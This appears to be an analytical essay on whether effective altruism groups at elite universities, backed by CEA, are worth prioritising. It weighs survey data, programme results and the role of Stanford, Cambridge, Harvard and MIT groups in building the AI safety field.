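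To separate the two explanations, Chetty and colleagues studied applicants on Ivy-Plus waiting lists, some of whom eventually got a place. Comparing these applicants would be misleading if colleges took the most promising people from their lists, so the economists checked how other Ivy-Plus colleges had judged them. The other colleges had not favored the applicants who got a place over those who didn't, which suggests that the final choice depended on things like whether the college orchestra needed a particular instrument. This reasoning assumes that admissions offices broadly agree about who is promising.

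Chetty and colleagues estimated that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average selective flagship public university increases the same student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It also nearly doubles the student's chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples their chance of working at a prestigious firm.

Average earnings hardly changed. This agrees with earlier research by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger, which many people took to mean that elite colleges make little difference. Attending an elite college apparently does little for the typical student but improves the chance of an exceptional career, which is the kind CEA cares about. The economists got similar results when they compared students who were admitted to both kinds of college but chose differently.

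The result for prestigious firms is partly circular because the economists defined these firms as employers that hire an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. The top of their list does overlap closely with outside rankings of hospitals, research institutions and non-profits, so the measure has some validity. The earnings result is not circular, but the economists measured earnings at 33, and a high salary at that age is a weak guide to who will run a government department at 55.

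The study does not estimate how much attending an Ivy-Plus college raises a person's chance of becoming a senator or chief executive, but rough arithmetic suggests that selection matters a great deal. Ivy-Plus graduates are at least 50 times overrepresented in the Senate. Even if attending such a college instead of a flagship tripled a person's chance of becoming a senator, they would still be overrepresented by a factor of about 17 because of the talent, ambition and family background they brought with them, and whatever a flagship would have done for them anyway.

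Children from the richest 1% of families are more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with the same test scores. Two-thirds of this gap comes from admissions decisions, and the rest from who applies and who accepts a place. Chetty and colleagues estimated that these decisions give the richest families 114 extra places in a class of 1,650, about 7% of the total. Flagship public universities show no such preference.

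Nearly half of the admissions advantage comes from favouring the children of alumni. The rest comes from recruiting athletes and from ratings of non-academic qualities such as leadership. None of these three predicted greater success after college, but test scores and academic ratings did. Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026) quotes the economists' estimate that dropping all three preferences would raise the share of students from outside the richest 5% of families by 8.8 percentage points.

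These admissions preferences weaken the ability version only a little, because most of an Ivy-Plus class did not get in through them. They have more bearing on why Ivy-Plus graduates become influential. By their early thirties, the children of alumni do no better than their classmates, which suggests that family connections are not the main reason, although family money might help more later, for instance in a Senate campaign.

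In the Harvard and Maryland example, the effect of attending Harvard multiplies the advantage from selection. Suppose an organiser at each university gets to know 200 random students. About 150 at Harvard and 50 at Maryland will have scored at least 1460, so Harvard starts with a threefold advantage. If attending Harvard makes a student 1.5 times as likely to become influential, as it does for top earnings, the advantage rises to 4.5 times. If it makes a student three times as likely, roughly as it does for working at a prestigious firm, the advantage rises to nine times.

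If the Maryland organiser can find 200 students who scored at least 1460, perhaps through the honours college, Harvard's advantage almost disappears with a multiplier of 1.5, at about 1.1. With a multiplier of three, it is 2.25. For technical research, where connections matter less, the multiplier could be close to one. Maryland would then have the advantage, with 200 promising students to Harvard's 150.

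## What the groups at top universities achieved

The main evidence that groups at top universities changed what some students went on to do is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020, a few months before CEA published its list. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reported that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for about half of the benefit that respondents got from all EA groups. CEA quoted this result when it launched the Campus Specialist programme.

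### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy invited people to take the survey if they did, or hoped to do, work it considered important for the long-term future, such as AI safety, biosecurity or building the EA movement, and if their careers looked especially valuable. Only people it invited could take part. Advisers in these fields suggested names. As a rough standard, Open Philanthropy asked them to suggest people they would want to keep in the field even if it meant their second-favourite organisation missed out on a $150,000 donation. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Each respondent received $200.

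Respondents rated how much various organisations, writings and groups had helped them to have a positive impact, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into "impact points". For groups, Rose and Claire Zabel also read the written answers, and they changed eight of the 155 ratings because they didn't seem to fit the person's story. They then calculated each group's share of the points twice, first counting all respondents equally (the unweighted share) and then counting them in proportion to the estimated value of their careers (the weighted share).

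The 155 respondents who had been in contact with a local group named 66 different groups. University groups received 64% of the unweighted points and 76% of the weighted points. Groups at 15 top universities received 56% and 61%, and the four leading universities alone received 44% and 53%. Subtracting these figures from one another divides the points into four separate categories:

| Where the group was | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
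|---|---|---|
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |
| The other 11 top universities | 12% | 8% |
| Universities outside the top 15 | 8% | 15% |
| Cities, countries and other groups | 36% | 24% |

This is good evidence that four universities mattered a great deal, but much weaker evidence for a list of 17. The other 11 top universities together received fewer weighted points than universities outside the top 15, partly because Rose's top 15 did not include Berkeley. Counting Berkeley as a top university changes the weighted shares to 12% for the other top universities and 11% for those outside, which still doesn't suggest a large advantage. The outside universities may have had more groups, so the average group there may have done worse. But the differences are small enough that a few respondents with very high weights could have reversed them.

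When respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey listed the few things that had affected them most, they named local groups more often than any of the other organisations and writings it had asked about. But according to Rose, groups and online discussion platforms together accounted for only 10% to 20% of the total impact, compared with 60% to 70% for organisations such as 80,000 Hours. The groups at the four leading universities therefore accounted for at most about a tenth of the total.

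The age of the groups explains some of the gap between universities. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were much older than some of the others, which started in 2016 or later. Rose thought that most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so a group that started in 2017 had little time to help anyone the survey would count. The weights also favoured older groups, because people who had worked in these fields for longer tended to get higher weights. Rose suggested that the low scores of universities such as Princeton and MIT might mean that groups there could achieve much more. CEA included MIT in its 2024 pilot but not Princeton.

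The choice of respondents may also have favoured the same places. The advisers were well-connected people in their fields, and some worked for organisations that the survey asked about. CEA was based in Oxford, and Stanford is close to the many EA organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, so advisers would more easily have come to know an able graduate of either university than one in Trondheim or Santiago. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people doing valuable work because neither it nor its advisers knew them.

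Quite a few respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that doing so was what had helped them. Organising can clearly benefit the organiser, but a student at an unlisted university could gain the same experience. These responses provide little evidence of how much the groups helped the students who came to their meetings.

The survey respondents were also judging for themselves what had helped them, and few people can know what they would have done without a group they joined at 19. Those who lost interest or disliked the group would rarely have been invited to take the survey, so it cannot show whether a group that inspired five future researchers also put off ten others.

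The lack of any information on costs is the most serious gap for deciding where to send the next organiser. In November 2021, the four leading universities had about eight of the 17 full-time equivalents of funded organiser time at the focus universities. With nearly half the staff, they should have produced a large share of the results. Comparable figures for the years covered by the survey would show whether they achieved more per organiser or simply had more organisers. No later survey of the same kind appears to be public, so evidence from after 2021 has to come mostly from CEA's own programmes.

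### The Campus Specialist programme as a trial

When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched the Campus Specialist programme, it aimed for at least a dozen top universities to have a Campus Centre with dozens of engaged students by 2024. Each centre was meant to help at least eight people a year begin a career working on the world's most important problems, or about 100 a year across all the centres. CEA thought a dozen centres "very plausible" because a few groups were already on track.

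Most groups were short of organisers. CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%* (2021) reported that 13 of the 17 focus universities had at least one funded organiser, up from six a year earlier, but most of the new organisers were part-time. CEA thought each focus university could use at least two full-time organisers. Only Cambridge, with the equivalent of 3.5, and Oxford, with two, had that many. Chicago had less than one day a week of funded organiser time, and Caltech, Princeton and Hong Kong had none.

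Money was not the main obstacle. CEA was willing to consider a budget of up to $3 million a year for one campus, which could have paid for research fellowships, large retreats, training courses or a co-working space. One group was already holding a small conference for about 70 people every week of term. But a centre that spent $3 million and helped eight people would have spent $375,000 on each of them. If three quarters of them would have chosen the same careers without its help, the cost rises to $1.5 million for each person whose choice it changed.

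A reader from One for the World feared that such budgets would dwarf other groups, and thought the programme might dominate even if it was less effective than its rivals. The reader also worried that the money might overwhelmingly favour longtermism, which already received far more than other causes. The programme ended too soon to show how several years of such spending would affect a campus.

CEA's survey of organisers contributed to the decision to end it. In January 2022 CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate how useful they found 13 kinds of support from CEA and eight kinds from other people and organisations. On average, they rated CEA's support 4.2 out of 7 and the other support 5.1. Organisers of less developed groups at focus universities gave both higher ratings, but they also rated CEA's support lower, at 4.8 compared with 5.4. The other support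 included advice from Open Philanthropy staff, visits from Stanford's organisers and a winter retreat run by Lightcone, an organisation that provides offices and events for the community.

These gaps are not large, and the first survey must have been small, since the three universities had only about seven full-time equivalents between them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pointed out that it had divided its work into more categories, which may have lowered the average, and that it had intended some of its retreats for less committed organisers. A service that a few people find extremely useful and everyone else ignores will also get a poor average. Still, organisers found calls with CEA staff, a central part of what CEA offered, less useful than calls with other people.

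CEA had started the programme partly because organisers said they wanted more management and job security, but its weekly management calls were less effective than it had hoped. Requests for basic help at the focus universities more than tripled in a year. The head of the groups team spent much of her time hiring and too little on the campuses, and her staff had little time to experiment. The team also learned slowly, because hiring for a Campus Centre took six months and testing a new measure of success took at least a semester. Some staff were more interested in projects that belonged elsewhere, such as recruiting directly for AI safety.

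CEA believed that at least ten part-time organisers at top universities would not have taken the job without its work. In the second half of 2021 it also assessed more than 50 funding applications, answered 200 requests for calls and brought 125 people to retreats. This work may eventually have helped students, but these figures don't measure how many changed their plans.

CEA blamed its delivery of the programme rather than the choice of universities, and most of the evidence supports this explanation. CEA closed the programme before any Campus Specialist could have completed the two-year term. The programme did not show whether a well-staffed centre at Yale or Columbia would have helped eight people a year.

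However, some of the difficulties came from the strategy itself. CEA needed people with a rare combination of qualities at more than a dozen campuses at once, but its money and encouragement mostly produced part-time student organisers. It was also competing with several other organisations in the movement that wanted to help the same campuses. An hour of advice may make more difference to a new group at a less famous university, where fewer people are offering to help. Organisers in CEA's accelerator for new groups rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.1 out of 10, although CEA asked a different question at the focus universities.

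### Results for each member of staff

While the programme was running, CEA said it was analysing whether the focus universities or its lighter programme for other groups produced more highly engaged EAs per full-time staff member. In November 2021, it planned to work with organisers at the focus universities to count how many people had become highly engaged over the previous two school years. In April 2022, *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) promised a separate report on the focus universities. CEA announced the end of the focus university programme soon afterwards and appears never to have published the comparison.

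Rothman and Gledhill mentioned an internal CEA analysis which found that EA Israel, one of the strongest city and national groups, had an impact comparable to that of EA Oxford, one of the strongest groups at a focus university. They did not explain how CEA had measured impact. If the finding is right, a good national group can match one of the four university groups that did best in the 2020 survey, but it does not show how the average national group compares.

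Their update also includes estimates of how many students started an introductory fellowship in person in 2021, about 720 at focus universities and 780 at others. The focus universities received about half of the groups team's attention and had 48% of these students, while the other half of the team's attention also had to cover city and national groups. CEA was therefore getting no more new participants for its time at the focus universities than elsewhere, and probably fewer. Its case for focusing on these universities depended on their participants being more likely to become highly engaged, or doing more good if they did.

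The closest thing to a published figure on highly engaged members comes from CEA's *Retrospective* on the accelerator, which covers the 63 groups in 21 countries that took part in autumn 2022. Organisers of 27 groups reported that 55 to 66 of their members in total had become highly engaged that semester. CEA thought organisers tended to overestimate, and made a "very, very rough guess" that 15 to 25 people had become highly engaged because their group existed. The programme used about 0.9 years of staff time, so this comes to 17 to 28 people per year of staff time.

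CEA never released a matching figure for the focus universities, so the table below estimates one. CEA thought top campuses were producing eight to ten highly engaged EAs a year, and its focus university team had four members, one of them part-time. The estimates assume that all 17 universities did as well as the top campuses and that the team amounted to 3.5 full-time staff. They cover two assumptions about how many of the highly engaged EAs were additional.

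| Programme | Additional people a year | Per year of CEA staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Focus universities, a quarter additional | 34–43 | 10–12 |
| Focus universities, half additional | 68–85 | 19–24 |
| Accelerator, CEA's guess | 15–25 in one semester | 17–28 |

On these assumptions, the focus universities did about as well as the accelerator or worse. The estimate favours the focus universities in one way, since several had hardly any organisers and could not have produced eight people. It also favours the accelerator, because CEA's guess credits the programme with everything the groups achieved. When CEA asked organisers what they would have done without the accelerator, 10 of the 20 who answered said their semester would have been the same or very similar, and only six said they would not have run a fellowship.

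The table includes only people who worked for CEA. The accelerator also used experienced organisers as mentors and paid stipends to 104 students, while the focus universities had the 17 full-time equivalents of funded organisers. The two programmes were not entirely separate, since Berkeley and Georgetown, both focus universities, had taken part in the accelerator's first round. A fair comparison would count all the paid time on each side and ask both sets of groups the same questions.

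By then CEA had doubts about the measure. It complained that the definition of a highly engaged EA did not specify which actions qualified as significant, and that organisers interpreted it in very different ways. An enthusiastic new organiser might count someone whom an experienced one would not, which would inflate the accelerator's figures more than Oxford's or Stanford's.

Groups at other universities may also recruit a larger share of people who would not have got involved otherwise. In its review of summer 2023, CEA wrote that the people it helped at universities outside the top tier tended to be "particularly counterfactual", meaning they would have been unlikely to get involved without a group. It had many examples of such people doing work it considered really important. A Stanford student who never joins the EA group may still meet somebody from the movement at a party or an internship,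 which is unlikely for a student in Mississippi. CEA gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether this difference is big enough to offset Stanford's higher concentration of promising students.

### Stanford's repeated revivals

Stanford's group has received more attention than any other, and its record shows that a group at a top university can achieve a lot but can also disappear quickly. After the group lapsed in 2016, its recovery depended on one student, Kuhan Jeyapragasan. He told 80,000 Hours that he had often skipped its Sunday meetings because he had homework due the next day and felt intimidated by how little he knew. In 2019 he went to a CEA retreat for organisers, but only because another member couldn't go. There he heard about CEA's grants and decided that running the group would be a much better use of his time than the work he had planned.

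With a grant, Jeyapragasan spent about 40 hours a week on EA while finishing a master's degree. By August 2021, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Stanford EA had turned about ten people who knew little about EA into people dedicated to an EA career. It had also given at least five already committed people more motivation and contacts. Its members had run the first worldwide rounds of CEA's online courses, which reached more than 500 people, and had helped to set up the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran a summer research programme for about 70 people. Jeyapragasan thought that 10 to 20 hours a week would have been enough for the most useful parts of the job, which were running a good introductory fellowship and talking with promising members.

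The Stanford group is probably the best single example in favour of supporting groups at top universities. CEA provided a retreat and a grant, and the group went on to help build several other projects, including some that now train AI safety researchers, though this nearly didn't happen. Stanford's good score in the 2020 survey is a little odd, because most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, and the group was nearly inactive for most of that time. Perhaps a few people from 2015, or a few whom Jeyapragasan recruited just before the survey, rated it very highly.

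Stanford EA later needed reviving again, and CEA says it helped to do this in 2025. The group reported that after a semester of work it had two organisers and about 12 interested members. It praised CEA's support, but one of its co-presidents was about to leave for a research fellowship, and it was looking for a successor. It was also advertising for new board members on its website because earlier leaders had taken leave for career opportunities.

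The group exists to help people find opportunities such as research fellowships, so the better it does this, the faster it may lose its own organisers. Any student group has this problem, but it matters more to a strategy that relies on ten campuses than to one that supports hundreds, because if two of the ten groups lapse in the same year, a fifth of them are gone.

Something similar happened at Penn, another pilot university. In *Help revive EA at UPenn*, Hazem, a first-year engineering student, wrote that the group had been inactive since spring 2024. He and one other organiser were restarting it with about ten interested students, had held three social events, and were starting to seek support from CEA. CEA had listed Penn among the groups whose organisers joined its pilot in July 2024. If both accounts are right, the organiser who joined did not manage to keep the group going.

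### The pilot universities since 2024

The pilot is a second attempt to find out what intensive help can do at top universities. Joris and colleagues set targets for each of the ten groups to reach by the 2026–2027 academic year. Each group should produce at least eight new highly engaged people a year, have 50 students finish an introductory fellowship, and have 15 to 20 members attend EA conferences. It should also have a written handover process, so that a change of leaders doesn't undo its work. As an interim target, CEA wanted at least seven groups to have strong succession plans and committed new organisers in 2025–2026.

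The newest results, from Li and colleagues, cover 2025. The table compares them with the targets, assuming the pilot still had ten groups.

| Average for each pilot group | 2024 | 2025 | Target for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged members | 3.6 | 8.4 | At least 8 new people a year |
| Students who finished an introductory fellowship | 11 | 24 | At least 50 |
| People at introductory events | 21 | 64 | None published |

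The 2025 figure of 84 highly engaged members does not show that the groups have reached the target, because it counts everyone who was highly engaged that year, while the target counts only people who newly become so. If members typically stay highly engaged for two years before graduating, 84 members would mean about 42 new ones a year, roughly half the target. Groups may also differ widely from the average. A revived group with a dozen interested members is unlikely to have eight who are highly engaged, so other groups must have considerably more.

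The groups also had less than half as many students finishing a fellowship as CEA wants by 2027. They may still reach that number, because the number of people coming to introductory events more than tripled in 2025, and some who came late in the year would not have finished a fellowship until 2026.

The pilot groups do not seem better at turning interested students into committed ones. In 2025 they had 36 highly engaged members for every 100 students who finished a fellowship, while the other groups that CEA supports had about 39. In 2024 the figures were 32 and 31. If students at top universities were much more ready to act on EA ideas, or if more intensive mentoring made them so, the pilot groups should have a higher ratio. Advocates' main argument is that these students will do more good later, but CEA's figures do not yet measure that.

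CEA's delivery appears to have improved since the Campus Specialist programme. In September 2024, organisers gave the pilot 9.6 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. Mentoring also started in July instead of late August, which gave organisers time to plan before students arrived. These organisers had chosen to take part, and pleasing them is easier than changing someone's career. But if organisers are now getting what they need, poor results in 2027 would be harder to blame on CEA's support.

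It is unclear how much of the growth CEA caused, because its groups team was short of staff at the time. In *Growing requires growth*, a post about her departure from CEA, McCurdy (2026) wrote that she had moved much of the team's time to CEA's wider plans for growth and that "the Groups team suffered". The pilot groups still more than doubled their membership. CEA may have used the team's remaining time very well, or the groups may have been recovering for other reasons, such as new organisers or a general return of interest in EA after the collapse of FTX. Other CEA programmes also grew that year.

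McCurdy described the pilot's current aim as "good groups at top universities year over year". This is less ambitious than the ten exceptional groups CEA described in 2024, but after what happened at Stanford and Penn, it may be more useful. A group that helps four people a year for a decade achieves more than one that helps ten a year for two years and then closes.

CEA could learn more from the pilot by tracking the seven focus universities it left out. Princeton, Brown and Georgetown have students much like those at Yale and Columbia, and their groups can still get CEA's ordinary support. If the pilot groups grow faster than the groups left out, the intensive help is probably the reason. If they all grow at a similar rate, CEA could give its extra attention to other campuses without losing much.

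## How groups at top universities fed AI safety

On the usual route from a campus group into AI safety, a student hears that advanced AI could be dangerous, joins a reading group, goes to a retreat or conference, wins a place on a research fellowship, and then takes a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government body. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a *First Monday* paper by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, opens with an imagined computer science student who follows much of this route. The student joins a campus club, reads books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about AI and the future. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety research in their spare time.

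Ahmed and co-authors think many people's careers have roughly followed this path. But until about 2021, a student who had finished a reading group had few obvious places to go next. Organisers at Stanford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT helped create the later steps, and this work may have mattered more to AI safety than the careers of their own members.

### Stanford's course, institute and "funnel"

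Stanford students could encounter the subject in class. In 2018, Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, began developing a first-year course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, expected students to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he found that some worried more about AI becoming as intelligent as humans and destroying them, according to a 2023 *Washington Post* report reprinted in the *Anchorage Daily News*.

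The course led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which professors and students launched in May 2020. By June 2022 it had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $185,000 from two other funders, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. SERI ran reading groups, talks and a summer research programme. Few student clubs could offer this kind of research experience or the public backing of two professors.

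Gabriel Mukobi came to AI safety through Stanford's EA group. He cared most about animal welfare when he joined, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022 AI had improved so much that he took the warnings seriously. That spring the EA group's organisers decided to start a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi explained that talks about AI had attracted students the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the introductory EA fellowship and chosen not to apply. Some existing members also felt that the EA group had become only about AI.

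Mukobi drew his plan for the new group as a tree. Emails to the whole university and short announcements in lectures would bring a wide range of students to an hour-long introduction with free food and books. Organisers would then use reading groups as a "funnel" to find the students who understood the ideas and wanted to work on them. The most promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly co-working sessions and invitation-only retreats. The group would "do everything we can" to get each of them a job. Graduates already in the field would come back as mentors.

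Mukobi also meant the reading groups to help students decide against AI safety. He expected many to drop out because the work did not suit them, and he did not want to push them into it. He worried more about losing good students because they felt out of place or forgot the reading.

The plan needed many organisers. Mukobi calculated that somebody with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students, meet five core members individually and run one event. Four such people could support 64 readers and 20 core members. He would have recommended the plan only to campuses with an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. Stanford had an established group, but several of CEA's focus universities had no funded organiser in late 2021.

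The *Washington Post* reported that Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader up to $80,000 a year. The fellowship also offered $14,500 towards health insurance and a yearly group budget of up to $100,000. Open Philanthropy replied that only someone organising full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000, and that most grants were much smaller. As a typical example, it gave one American group's yearly budget of about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for software and $3,000 for a retreat. A reading group is therefore cheap to run if its student leaders are unpaid. Money makes more difference to how many hours they can spend on it and whether members can travel.

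About 100 students had completed Stanford AI Alignment's introductory or intermediate discussions by the summer of 2023. Mukobi considered the first year quite successful but noted that the group had departed significantly from his plan, so the tree is better evidence of the organisers' aims than of their actions. He had said his main measure of success was the number of members who found jobs in the field, but he did not publish a count. He went on to research technical AI governance, including how to evaluate language models and prevent their misuse.

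One of the best-known plans for an AI safety group came partly from Georgia Tech, which CEA never listed and so would have passed over under its strategy. Mukobi credited much of the plan's design to organisers there and at Harvard.

### Cambridge's course and the start of MATS

The AI safety discussion group run by the EA group at Cambridge in England read a new paper at each meeting, which left newcomers lost and taught experienced members little. In November 2020 Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind, offered to write a structured curriculum. The organisers tried it early in 2021 on ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, partly to train them to teach later rounds.

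They called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. About 150 participants and 25 facilitators took part in the next round, Ngo reported in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, and anyone could apply for the one after that. Participants met online in small groups to discuss the week's reading. Organisers from Stanford's SERI designed a version about AI governance with Ngo, according to Cambridge Effective Altruism's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme*, which offered each facilitator £800.

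The course was open to people anywhere, but the people who built it met because they were in Cambridge. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls meeting his two co-founders there, one of them from his own college. He had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and thought newcomers needed a faster way in. In 2022 the team left the student group and founded BlueDot Impact to concentrate on courses.

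BlueDot's first AI safety course had 400 participants. By 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its free courses, which also cover biosecurity, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. That is far more than any campus group could teach, but it doesn't measure how many students changed career. About half the participants in the summer 2021 round filled in a feedback form, and they thought they had become about 10% more likely to pursue AI safety. They were probably more enthusiastic than those who didn't respond.

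The Cambridge course also supplied the first recruits for MATS, now a large research fellowship in AI safety. SERI began it as a trial in late 2021. SERI MATS explained at the time that the organisers asked the Cambridge facilitators to suggest promising participants, interviewed the people suggested, and paid those they chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor, chose existing research for them to rewrite and expand. He used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research.

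A student anywhere could apply for the Cambridge course, but the first round of MATS required a recommendation from someone who had taught the course. Applicants therefore had to impress a facilitator from a small community in which Cambridge and Stanford organisers were prominent, though they didn't need to belong to a famous university's club themselves.

Stanford supplied organisers as well as the programme's name. Warlop and Zhang, who ran the first round, had worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research programmes, according to the ARM Fund, which helped fund the second round. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first round and just over $1 million for the second, which aimed to introduce the scholars to AI safety researchers in Berkeley, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

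MATS says its alumni have found jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government, and have founded organisations such as Apollo Research and Timaeus. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, says in MATS's 2026 call for applicants that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS's record is the strongest evidence that support for a few campuses shaped AI safety, because a CEA retreat and grant helped to revive Stanford's EA group, members of that group helped to set up SERI, and SERI started MATS.

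Somebody else might have started a similar fellowship, since funders had plenty of money and wanted more researchers. Strong groups elsewhere also created programmes. A student group at France's Écoles Normales Supérieures, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) never listed, set up ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps. Even so, CEA named Cambridge's group and SERI as examples of student groups that had grown into significant organisations.

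### Harvard and MIT

Harvard students founded an AI safety team in spring 2022. Within a year it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students in its fellowship, according to Nyandoro's student newspaper article *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*. MIT students formed their own group, MIT AI Alignment.

Late in 2022, four organisers set up the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to support both groups. One was Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had revived Stanford's EA group three years earlier. The founders thought the area needed more offices, advanced courses, research, events and internships. They began with a winter bootcamp in machine learning, based on a curriculum from Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris's organisation.

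The two groups have since received far more money than most groups. In December 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $612,470 for the MIT group's running costs and office, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists another $1.17 million for running both groups. The $1.17 million grant alone was about a fifth of what the University Organizer Fellowship gave to some 100 universities and cities between 2022 and 2024.

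The money and the location help students most with meeting researchers. MIT AI Alignment says the two groups hold a weekend workshop every semester for students, professors and professionals. Speakers in April 2025 included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Students who attend can learn what each organisation is looking for and may meet someone they can ask for advice or a referral, which online courses rarely offer.

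Students from other universities benefit too. CAIAC, another student AI safety group, met groups from Boston University and Georgia Tech at the April workshop. Open Philanthropy also gave the Boston organisation $78,000 for a workshop for AI safety organisers.

Besides supporting student groups, the organisation ran its first summer research fellowship in 2025. Some of the fellows joined Redwood Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's job advertisement *Research Manager, AI Safety* describes plans to double the number of fellows in 2026 and quadruple the staff.

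### Getting in from another university

The number of AI safety groups at universities has grown from almost none to about 70 within a few years, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*, which collects the views of organisers from 13 of them. Most organisers think BlueDot's curricula are a good basis for an introductory course. They prefer to send members to outside research programmes such as MATS and SPAR, because groups that ran their own projects had mixed results at best. A student in Buenos Aires, where two people recently started a group, can therefore study much the same material as one at Harvard and apply to the same fellowships.

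Recruiting students can also be cheap. The organisers considered university mailing lists one of the best ways to advertise, and in Buenos Aires a sympathetic faculty member sent the emails. Getting into a fellowship is now the harder step.

MATS made 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of about 5.5%, according to an unsigned analysis of how it chose its fellows. It scored applicants for experimental research 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. The research score counted in full if an applicant's experience closely matched the work they wanted to do, but at only 60% if it was distant. Someone with eight out of ten in every category would have scored 8 overall with closely matching experience and 6.4 with distant experience.

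The formula doesn't include the applicant's university, but a student with an AI safety researcher on campus has a better chance of getting the right experience before applying. A well-funded campus can therefore help applicants even when the people choosing fellows ignore its name.

Fellowships give participants some of the same advantages. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The answers probably overstate the program's benefits, since successful alumni are more likely to reply, but they suggest that newcomers need contacts and credentials as well as training.

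One commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* had applied to one fellowship after another for six months without success. Another reader recommended taking an introductory course, applying for paid fellowships, trying less competitive unpaid programmes if rejected, and then applying for the paid ones again. This is sensible advice for people who can afford to work unpaid. A fellowship may not lead straight to a job. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships, over 10% of whom went on to do another fellowship.

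The open route works for some people who had no campus group. One MATS research manager spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team, and changed careers in 2025 after taking courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. He has a degree from Yale, so an entrant who never joined a student group may still come from a top university.

Location still matters. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and now runs in-person programmes to give people context and connections. Someone who learned about AI safety online may therefore need to spend time near the main employers, as students at Stanford and Berkeley already do.

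### Academic and ethical criticism

Edwards worried that students were learning to do research without experts to check it. He found the writing on AI safety forums readable, and noticed that authors revised it in response to comments, as they might after peer review. But he thought this had created "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

The *Washington Post* quoted a line from Mukobi's plan that seemed to confirm this. He intended to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not think the problem worth working on. The *Post* left out the rest of the sentence, in which Mukobi said he would still ask to speak briefly in their classes and avoid them only until the group had a better reputation. It is still odd for a student research group to avoid the experts most likely to disagree with it. The organisers of the 13 groups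 later concluded nearly the opposite, that most large groups were doing too little to involve professors. At Stanford, a postdoctoral researcher was due to teach a regular computer science course on alignment soon after the *Post*'s report.

Ahmed and co-authors make a broader criticism, arguing that AI safety's recruitment and research support each other through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Students learn which problems matter from the same community that later judges their work. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed said at a Stanford workshop that the community's shared ideology had made it enviably good at building a field and spreading its ideas. Their account explains how a few campuses could have so much influence, but it does not show that the community is wrong about AI.

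Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the *Post* that people worried about extinction had "hijacked" the conversation, drawing attention away from existing harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. Student organisers appear less hostile to AI ethics than this suggests. Almost all those who voted on the question thought an AI safety group should work with any AI ethics club on campus, though they were wary of joint courses that would dilute their focus.

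The route may also train people who go on to make AI more powerful. Mukobi thought his group would be worthwhile even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, because AI companies already had plenty of capabilities researchers. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni described their work as AI capabilities, and two of them were helping to train new models at Anthropic. Three is a small number, but safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. One of the two at Anthropic described the job as "alignment and pretraining", and a graduate who joins an AI company's safety team also helps that company release its products.

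### Penn, and students who arrive already persuaded

By 2024 all the former organisers of Penn's EA group had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (April 2026). Their departures probably explain why CEA's pilot could not keep the group going.

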